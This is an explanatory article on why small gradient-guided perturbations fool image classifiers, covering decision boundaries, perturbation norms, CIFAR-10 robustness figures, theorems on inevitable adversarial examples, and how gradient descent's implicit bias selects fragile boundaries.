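# Why small gradient-guided changes push inputs across a neural network's decision boundary

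## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Most image classifiers are neural networks. Engineers fit a network's internal numbers, called weights, to a large set of labelled examples rather than writing rules for each class. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the classifier mislabel it while people still see the original class.

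### Images as points, training as descent

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. All possible images fill a cube in this space with sides of length 1. Photographs occupy almost none of the cube, and picking the 3,072 values at random produces coloured static.

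The classifier takes a point x, computes ten class scores, f_1(x) to f_10(x), and returns the class with the highest score. Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, starts with the simplest case, f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a 10 × 3,072 table of weights and b holds ten more numbers, 30,730 in all. A neural network chains many steps of this kind, with a simple non-linear operation between them, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The scores can then vary non-linearly with x.

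Scores can take any value, so a function called softmax converts them into confidences that add up to 1. The course note *Linear Classifier* (2019) gives the usual formula, in which the confidence in class i is exp(f_i) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes j, where f_i is the score for class i. If the only classes are cat, dog and ship, and a picture scores 3, 2 and −1 for them, the confidences are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Softmax computes these percentages from the scores alone, without checking whether the picture resembles anything in the training data, so a classifier can return 99% confidence for an image of static.

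The loss measures the network's error. For one labelled image, it is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is 0.33; if it shows a dog, the loss is 1.33. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training images small, usually by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

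### The decision boundary

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x for which the two classes have equal scores, f_i(x) = f_j(x). Softmax gives the two classes equal confidence at these inputs. Crossing this boundary doesn't change the network's answer if a third class scores higher than both, so the decision boundary that matters in practice is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal.

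For the linear classifier, the equation is (w_i − w_j) · x + b_i − b_j = 0, where w_i is the row of weights for class i. This describes a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a 3,071-dimensional hyperplane in the input space of CIFAR-10. A deep network's boundary can curve, but because the scores change continuously with x, any unbroken path from a point labelled "cat" to a point labelled "dog" must still cross it. The distance from an image to the nearest point on the boundary is that image's input margin.

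People labelled 50,000 training images. The training loss is an average with one term for each of these images, so two networks that give them the same scores have the same training loss, however much they disagree on other inputs. Each image consists of 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10 to the power 7,398 distinct images, and the classifier gives an answer for every one of them. The labels constrain the decision boundary only by requiring the training images to fall on the correct side of it. Where the boundary runs between those images depends on the form of the network and the training procedure.

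### How to measure a small change

A perturbation, written δ, is the list of 3,072 changes that an attacker adds to an image x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for classifiers under attack, counts a perturbation as successful if δ lies within a permitted set and a wrong class gets the highest score at x + δ. The permitted set usually contains every δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

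Two norms are common. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10 the benchmark allows ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of its range. The longest perturbation within this budget changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, and its ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The cube's longest diagonal, from a black image to a white one, is about 55.4.

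The benchmark's separate ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker who spreads this evenly can move each value by only about 2.3 steps, but one who changes a single value can shift it by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither norm closely matches human vision. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a change of ε to one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ size as a change of ε across the whole image, although the two do not look equally large to a person.

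The definition only works if the change leaves the true class the same. If someone edits a picture of a cat until it shows a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct. Croce and colleagues therefore use perturbation budgets from earlier work, which researchers chose so that the correct label should stay the same for every normal input. They also grant that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

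In principle, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers report the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within a stated budget. RobustBench, for example, uses a fixed series of four attacks called AutoAttack. The reported figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Weak or badly tuned attacks have made many defences look stronger than they were.

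*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 labels 99.5% of the unaltered test images correctly. Among 98 networks from 2018 to 2024 trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, or up to eight steps per pixel value, the most robust labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Changes this small therefore make even that network mislabel about 18 more images in every 100.

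### Two discoveries in 2013

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many accounts begin with deep networks instead, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack classifiers that compute one continuous score and compare it with a threshold. They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s. Then they altered a 3 step by step along the gradient of the score, capping the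 total change at 5,000 grey levels, an average of 6.4 out of 255 per pixel. The classifier labelled the result a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

Biggio and colleagues ran a more practical test on classifiers that detected malicious PDF files from counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so they only added keywords. Five to ten additions almost always got the malware past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks held up better at first because their score was almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack hardly any direction. An extra term that pulled the files towards known legitimate ones solved that problem.

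The same paper contains an early version of the argument about unlabelled space. In regions where real data almost never fall, errors add almost nothing to the loss that training minimises, and a finite training set provides little evidence. The classifier's score there is "relatively unconstrained", as Biggio and colleagues put it. They saw this mainly as a problem for the attacker, whose search could enter such a region and get stuck.

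Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found this weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They had expected a good network to give high confidence to the correct class everywhere within a small radius of a training image, because tiny changes do not normally turn one object into another. To test this, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a wrong class of their choice. They tried small networks on MNIST, AlexNet trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and a network with about a billion weights trained on some ten million YouTube images. For every sample, they found an altered copy that the network misclassified and that was hard to tell from the original by eye. One set of altered photographs were all classified as "ostrich". Across 64 examples for AlexNet, the average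 distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel value, or less than two steps out of 255.

The direction of a change evidently mattered far more than its size, since random changes of similar size did almost nothing. One of their MNIST networks had an error rate of 1.54% on test digits. Distortions chosen by the search, averaging 0.065, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

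Based on this contrast, Szegedy and colleagues first guessed, tentatively, that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability. A test set would then rarely or never contain one, and random sampling around an image would seldom hit one. But the pockets would have to be everywhere, because the search found an adversarial example near virtually every image. Szegedy and colleagues compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are dense on the number line although a number drawn at random is practically never rational.

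Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison between adversarial examples and rational numbers into a classifier. It labels real numbers as positive or negative and misclassifies exactly the rational ones. It has zero probability of error on a randomly drawn real number, yet there are numbers it gets wrong arbitrarily close to every number. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still have errors near every input. Tanay and Griffin object that the example doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

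A network could not follow such a rule literally. Its scores are continuous, so if a wrong class clearly wins at one point, it also wins throughout some small ball around that point, and the same holds for the right class around a correctly labelled image. Pockets in a real network would therefore have some volume and lie some distance from the image. The guess then becomes that the wrong regions near an image are small and disconnected from one another. Paiton and colleagues report measurements that contradict this.

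Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, but the difficulty they described remains whether or not the examples lie in pockets. A classifier that labels nearly all new photographs correctly must have found some real separation between the classes. People also see a cat and a truck as nothing alike, and images of different classes differ by much more, pixel by pixel, than the budgets allow an attacker to change. Yet a small change in the right direction moves almost any image into the region of another class. Tanay and Griffin named this the adversarial examples paradox, because the classes appear to be "both well-separated and intersecting everywhere". Both observations can hold because the separation is between the images themselves, while the small change is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, whose location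 the labels do not specify.

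## How far apart the classes lie and which boundaries could separate them

### Two points and a tilted line

The smallest useful training set has one positive example, at (1, 0), and one negative example, at (−1, 0). Suppose a linear classifier computes the score x1 + t·x2 and labels a point positive when the score is above zero. Its decision boundary is the line x1 + t·x2 = 0, and t sets the tilt. At t = 0 the line is vertical and midway between the points. As t grows, the line tilts towards the horizontal axis, on which both points lie.

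Since x2 is 0 for both points, their scores are 1 and −1 for every value of t, so every t gives the right labels and the same training loss. The input margin, however, is the distance from either point to the line, 1/√(1 + t²), which falls from 1 at t = 0 to about 0.1 at t = 10. At t = 10, the shortest move from (1, 0) to the line changes x2 by 0.099 and x1 by only 0.0099, even though x1 is the only coordinate in which the two examples differ.

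With thousands of coordinates, the margin can be small even if no single weight is large. Suppose the two examples have 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 images do, and still differ only in the first. A classifier that gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and each of the other 3,071 a weight of 0.2 has a margin of 1/√(1 + 3,071 × 0.04), or about 0.09.

The distance between the two examples sets only an upper limit on how far a boundary can stay from both. They are 2 apart, so no boundary between them can be more than 1 away from both. For photographs, finding this limit requires measurement, and showing that one boundary can stay nearly that far from every image at once requires a separate argument.

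### Distances between classes in four image collections

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. They studied MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from some of ImageNet's classes). For every training and test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances. The last column halves the training distance, because a boundary has to leave room for the images on both sides, and divides the result by the usual budget.

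| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images in the SVHN training set. Two were copies of the same picture, one labeled 1 and the other labeled 5. Keeping them would have made the smallest distance between classes zero, and every classifier would have gotten one of the copies wrong. The third image was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two noisy images.

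Separation in the ℓ∞ norm is a weak requirement, because two inputs can meet it by differing enough in a single value. The CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212, or 54 steps out of 255, could come from the red value of one pixel. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) note that there is no standard way to measure separation on a real dataset.

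The finding also holds for Euclidean distance. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, repeated the measurement and found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes were 2.83 apart. Half of that is 1.4, nearly three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. So in both norms, a boundary could separate these images and still be too far from each of them for an attack within the usual budget to cross.

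### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are r-separated, there is always a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust to changes of size r. It assigns each input to the class with the member nearest to that input.

An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, its distance to the cat class stays below r. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any other class can't fall by more than the length of the move, so it stays above r. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore still labels the image "cat". This holds for any norm and any number of dimensions, however tangled the classes are. In the two-point example, the nearest-class rule gives the vertical line at t = 0.

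The rule requires a list of every image each class could contain, which nobody has. If the training images stand in for the full classes, the rule becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image. This classifier labels every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, even after any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.106. On the CIFAR-10 test set, however, Park and colleagues measured only 18% accuracy with ℓ∞ distance and 35% with Euclidean distance, compared with 10% for guessing. Every test image is at least 0.22 away from all training images of other classes, but most are still closer to one of those images than to any training image of their own class.

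Park and colleagues conclude that separation between classes is not enough, and that images of one class must also lie closer to each other than to images of other classes. They find that raw pixels fall far short of this second condition, and they take this to mean that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the input space. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The nearest-neighbour result shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to an image's content, which rules out only the nearest-neighbour classifier. An ordinary network also works from pixels, and it labels CIFAR-10 test images far more accurately.

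Yang and colleagues also tested whether a standard network could represent a boundary of the kind their proof describes. They included the test images in the training data, which they describe as an unfair advantage. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100.00% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack at ε = 0.031. The figures for MNIST and SVHN were almost as high. The network is therefore flexible enough to keep its boundary away from 60,000 photographs at once, but this experiment doesn't measure performance on new images, because the network had trained on every image it was tested on. Without the test images, the same training method and architecture reached 83.87% accuracy and 41.75% under attack, so the difficulty lies in which boundary training selects from a limited sample.

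### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Other researchers have argued that any classifier's boundary must run close to most of the data. The simplest example is in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which uses two artificial classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class contains every point at distance 1 from the origin, and the other contains every point at distance 1.3. The classes are 0.3 apart everywhere, and a sphere of radius 1.15 would separate them perfectly.

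Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points from the two spheres, and it correctly classified all 20 million fresh points they tested it on. They then looked for errors too rare for that test to find by following the gradient from random starting points, pulling the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

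Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. For n = 500, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from the cap.

For a given error rate, a cap also keeps the errors as far as possible from the average point. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes of a given size have the smallest surroundings. If p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For one error in ten million, this estimate is only 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three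 designs, one of them with 29 million weights. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to this maximum.

The theorem applies only to a classifier that makes some errors, and a classifier can separate the spheres perfectly. A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary from an unlimited supply of training points, but not from a million. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect boundary, further training lowered the average loss but brought back adversarial examples within 1,000 steps. The original network's distance of 0.18 is small next to 1.25, but it is more than the 0.15 that a boundary midway between the spheres would guarantee. So the experiment explains how rare errors can lie near almost every point, but it doesn't show that boundaries must run much closer to the data than the separation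 of the classes allows.

### Theorems that apply to every classifier

Several theorems from 2018 extend this reasoning to less artificial data. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work with the cube that contains all possible images. Any classifier divides the cube among its classes, and at most one class can occupy more than half of it. For any other class, the region outside the class fills at least half the cube, and expanding that region by ε in every direction makes it cover almost all of the cube. The class's images that are correctly classified and safe from attack must lie in the small volume that remains uncovered. Unless the class's images are packed very densely,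 few of them can lie there.

How densely the class packs its images enters the formula as U, the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. For ℓ2 changes, a random image of the class is either misclassified or open to attack within ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For a class of pure static, U is 1, and the formula gives 93% at ε = 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the class would be almost impossible to defend. But if a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube with half the side length, U would be 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, a third of the diagonal of the full cube. Real photographs occupy far less of the full cube than this smaller cube does.

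For the ℓ∞ norm, which most benchmarks use, the guarantee on the cube is no better than for ℓ2 and gives no information at a perturbation size of 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube do expand that slowly, so the weakness doesn't come from the proof. They also list ways around the theorem. For example, a classifier might refuse to label most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into the refused region. If images lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite and the formula gives no useful bound. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little noise to give the surface some thickness.

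High dimension alone does not make classifiers easy to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the length of the images. The density U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. They then compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels, which has 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, and call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on an unknown data distribution.

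Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, also derive adversarial examples from the concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises such results as showing that, if the data are concentrated and the classifier makes any errors, an attacker can reach an error from most inputs with a mean squared change per pixel that shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. It also reports Shafahi and colleagues' result that the probability of an adversarial example approaches 1 if U stays bounded, but U does not stay bounded on enlarged MNIST.

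Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the density problem by assuming instead that a generator turns a list of d normally distributed random numbers into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by a distance s changes the image by at most L·s, and that no class makes up more than half of the images. Then, for any classifier, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so 2L is a tiny fraction of that length when d is large and L is small.

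This assumption conflicts with r-separation. A continuous path leads from the list for a cat to the list for a dog, and a generator without jumps turns that path into gradually changing pictures. Somewhere along it, the correct label has to change between two nearly identical images, so the classes touch. Any observer would have trouble telling them apart there, and Fawzi and colleagues say their bound applies to the human visual system too. They reason that if people do withstand small changes, smooth generators with many dimensions cannot be a correct model of natural images. Their definition of smoothness also allows generators that jump.

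### What the theorems predict for real images

Fawzi and colleagues calculated their bound for CIFAR-10, using a generator with d = 100 trained on the dataset. The bound implies that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by changes no larger than 10% of the image's length. Changes of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough for one with adversarial training. The networks were therefore 50 to 500 times more fragile than the bound requires.

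Most of that gap came from changes that the generator could not produce. When Fawzi and colleagues restricted the attack to images from the generator, the two ordinary networks withstood changes of about 0.5% and 0.6%, more than 20 times as much as before. They also proved that such a difference is avoidable. If a network first replaces each input with the nearest image from the generator, the unrestricted attack needs changes at least half as large as the restricted one. The geometry of the data may limit robustness, but changes far smaller than that limit fool these ordinary networks, mainly changes that lead away from the data.

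The results on MNIST are similar. Gilmer and colleagues asked how far away errors could be if they could be placed anywhere. They chose the direction in which the digits vary most and marked everything beyond a certain point along it as an error. This region contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away in the ℓ2 norm. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest errors only 1.3 away. The hypothetical region doesn't belong to any real classifier, so 6.59 is not a target for engineers. But the gap between the two distances means that the theorem about spheres cannot explain the MNIST network's fragility.

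Later studies calculated the minimum error rate that any classifier must have under attack. Yang and colleagues report that Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) and Pydi and Jog (2019) used optimal transport, a method for finding the best way to match up two distributions, and found a minimum of zero on standard datasets at typical budgets. This is limited support for the claim that a robust classifier exists, because the minimum has to be zero if the calculation uses a finite set of images whose classes are already more than twice the budget apart.

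Nobody can check the conditions of these theorems directly, because that would require knowing the full distribution of natural images. Xiong and colleagues report that most formal work on data and robustness assumes simple synthetic distributions that are unrealistic for real datasets. Comparisons with real networks are more informative, and they give little reason to think that the boundary has to lie close to the inputs.

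### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

A robust boundary could exist and still be less accurate than a fragile one. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens for a type of data they constructed. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, except in a small share of examples where it has the wrong sign. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is slightly positive when the label is +1 and slightly negative when it is −1.

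Suppose the strong feature, which is always ±1, has the correct sign 95% of the time, and there are 100 independent weak features with a mean of 0.3 for one class, −0.3 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is little better than a guess, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% under this attack, because a change of 0.6 cannot reverse the sign of ±1. A classifier can do better than 95% only by using the weak features, whose means the attacker can reverse.

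*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variant in which the best possible classifier is 94.4% accurate, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate both with and without an attack. These figures hold even with infinitely many training examples.

Yang and colleagues reply that image datasets differ from this construction. Its classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer limit. The proof also requires a budget at least as large as the distance between a weak feature's two means, whereas the usual budgets for images are well below the distances between classes. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

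Their measurements don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the construction with 100 weak features and measure them as Yang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10. The sample would pass the test for r-separation, even though the classes overlap and accuracy and robustness really do conflict. With so many random features, two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one, so the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Half of that is well above the budget of 0.6. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a finite dataset does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution.

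Human vision is evidence that photographs can be classified both accurately and robustly. If changes within the usual size limits leave the true label unchanged, as intended, people are about as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A smaller conflict between accuracy and robustness could remain in the last few percentage points of accuracy, which a network may gain from weak pixel patterns that people do not use.

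## Which boundary gradient descent selects

Many boundaries are consistent with the labels and the training loss. Gradient descent reaches only some of them, because it starts from particular weights and changes them by a particular rule. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias, and mostly study it to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still label new examples correctly. It also affects the distance between the boundary and the data, and this effect can differ sharply between linear classifiers and networks.

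### Linear classifiers approach the widest margin

A linear classifier for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, classifies x by the sign of w · x. The product q = y(w · x) is positive when the classification is correct. The logistic loss, which is the softmax loss for two classes, equals ln(1 + e^(−q)). It shrinks as q grows but never reaches zero. Once the classifier labels every training example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further without moving the boundary. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening w, and the boundary depends only on the direction in which w grows.

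The examples nearest the boundary control that direction. Suppose w has length 1 and gives q = 1 for one example and q = 2 for another. When w is ten times as long, the values are 10 and 20, and the first example contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as the second. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the nearest examples, so each step turns w to move the boundary away from them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some linear classifier labels all the training examples correctly, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 input margin. For the two points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the boundary therefore converges to the vertical line, however much the initial line tilts.

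The same result can be stated in a form that carries over to networks. The distance from x to the boundary is |w · x| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If we scale w so that the nearest example has q = 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖. The w with the widest margin is therefore the shortest one that gives every example a q of at least 1. Finding it means minimising ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

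### A margin in the space of weights

The simplest kind of network has one layer of hidden neurons between the input and the score:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

Neuron j is active when w_j · x + b_j is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The function max(0, ·) is called ReLU. Engineers usually call b_j a bias, but it is called the neuron's offset here to avoid confusion with implicit bias. The sign of f(x) gives the label. Let θ be the list of all the weights and offsets. Doubling every number in θ multiplies f(x) by four without changing its sign, so the boundary again depends only on the direction of θ. A network is called homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number multiplies its output by a fixed power of that number.

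Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved what happens to homogeneous networks under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that at some moment the average loss over the n training examples is below 1/n, which is possible only if the network labels all of them correctly. The loss then tends to zero, θ grows without limit, and its direction converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

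minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i · f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They play the same role for a constrained minimum as zero slope does for an ordinary one. A point that meets them is called a KKT point, and it need not be the overall minimum. The theorem holds for any initial weights, any number of neurons and any dataset, as long as the loss gets low enough. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the weights approximately meet the conditions after a finite time.

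The problem resembles the linear one, but ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights in both layers, and 1/‖θ‖ is not a distance between inputs. An input's distance from the boundary depends on its score and on how steeply f changes as the input moves. If the score is 2 and the slope nowhere exceeds 0.04, the input can move any distance below 50 without changing its label. For a linear classifier the slope is ‖w‖, so smaller weights always give a gentler slope. But of two networks that give the same scores to all the training examples, the one with the smaller ‖θ‖ can have the steeper slope.

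Sometimes the two margins agree. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two hidden neurons and one numerical input. The training set has two examples, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one, so the boundary with the largest margin is at 0, and its margin is 1. They proved that gradient descent converges to this boundary, but slowly. The shortfall in the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps, which is the same rate at which linear classifiers approach their limit.

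The formula for the boundary's position shows why. Its numerator settles at a constant that depends on how unequal the two initial weights were, while its denominator grows like ln(t). With a common choice of initial weights, the boundary starts at 0 and training first pushes it away from 0. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. In about a tenth of those, the numerator ended up at 1 or more, and getting within 0.01 of the best margin would then take more than 10^40 steps.

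They conclude that theorems about the limit of training give "a false sense of security". But at their learning rate of 0.05, the formula puts the boundary of a typical run about 0.04 from the best position after 200,000 steps, which leaves 96% of the best possible margin. Such slow convergence can't explain a boundary that leaves only a small fraction of that margin.

### A hundred clusters in 10,000 dimensions

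In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) found a family of datasets on which the two margins differ. The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a label, +1 or −1, and its examples scatter around a centre at distance √d from the origin. The centres are nearly at right angles to one another, so they are far apart. Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters because no classifier can be robust when examples with opposite labels lie close together, whatever the training method.

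In an example with d = 10,000 and k = 100, there are 50 clusters of each label. Their centres are all 100 from the origin and exactly at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, any two centres are √(100² + 100²), or about 141, apart, so a boundary could stay about 70 away from every centre.

A linear classifier can separate the clusters if w is the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. At a positive centre, only that centre's own term contributes to w · x, because all the others are at right angles to it, so the score is 100² = 10,000. The length of w is √100 × 100 = 1,000, so the boundary is only 10,000/1,000 = 10 away. The shortest path to it moves the input 1 unit along each of the 100 centre directions, away from the positive centres and towards the negative ones. Each of these moves removes 1% of the score. No linear classifier has a wider margin on these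 centres, so gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches this one.

A network with one neuron per cluster can do much better. In the construction by Frei and colleagues, neuron j has weights 4μ_j/d, where μ_j is the centre of cluster j, and an offset of −2. Its output is added to the score if the cluster's label is positive and subtracted if the label is negative. At its own centre the neuron produces 4 − 2 = 2. At every other centre it is inactive, because 0 − 2 is below zero. Moving an input away from a positive centre lowers that centre's neuron's output by at most 0.04 per unit of distance, and no other neuron can become active until the input has moved 50 towards that other neuron's centre. The score therefore stays positive for any move shorter than 50.

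The table shows which networks a small ‖θ‖² favours. All three give every centre a score of 1 or −1. The last column is the lowest ‖θ‖² each design can reach by rescaling its two layers.

| Network | Distance from a centre to the boundary | ‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each summing the 50 centres of one label | 10 | 0.28 |
| 100 neurons, one per cluster, no offsets | 14 | 2 |
| 100 neurons, one per cluster, with offsets | 50 | 200 |

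The network with the smallest weights is the most fragile. Summing the centres keeps the total weight small because one neuron covers 50 clusters. Separate neurons need more total weight, and offsets add the most, because each has to cancel half of its neuron's response to an input of length 100. But without offsets, separate neurons give little protection. Moving the input by about 2 units along its own centre direction and each of the 50 opposing ones makes 50 neurons slightly active, and their small outputs add up to more than the one large output.

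### From the linear intuition to trained ReLU networks

The worked example gives only the intuition, but Frei and colleagues proved a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks with any number of neurons. It applies to every KKT point, including those that are not the overall minimum. It requires at least k · ln²(d) training examples, or about 8,500 in the worked example, and each label must cover a sizable share of the clusters. Under these conditions, with high probability, gradient flow approaches a network that labels nearly all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its label for nearly all of them. Robust networks exist for the same data, with boundaries more than √d/8 away from nearly all examples when d is large. The ratio of √d to √(d/k) grows with the number of clusters. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so the exact distance of 10 holds for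 the linear classifier but not necessarily for every trained network.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which tie each neuron's weights to the training data:

w_j = v_j · Σ_i λ_i y_i x_i

The sum runs over the training examples on which neuron j is active, and each λ_i is zero or positive. Every weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs. The offset b_j is the same sum with each x_i replaced by 1.

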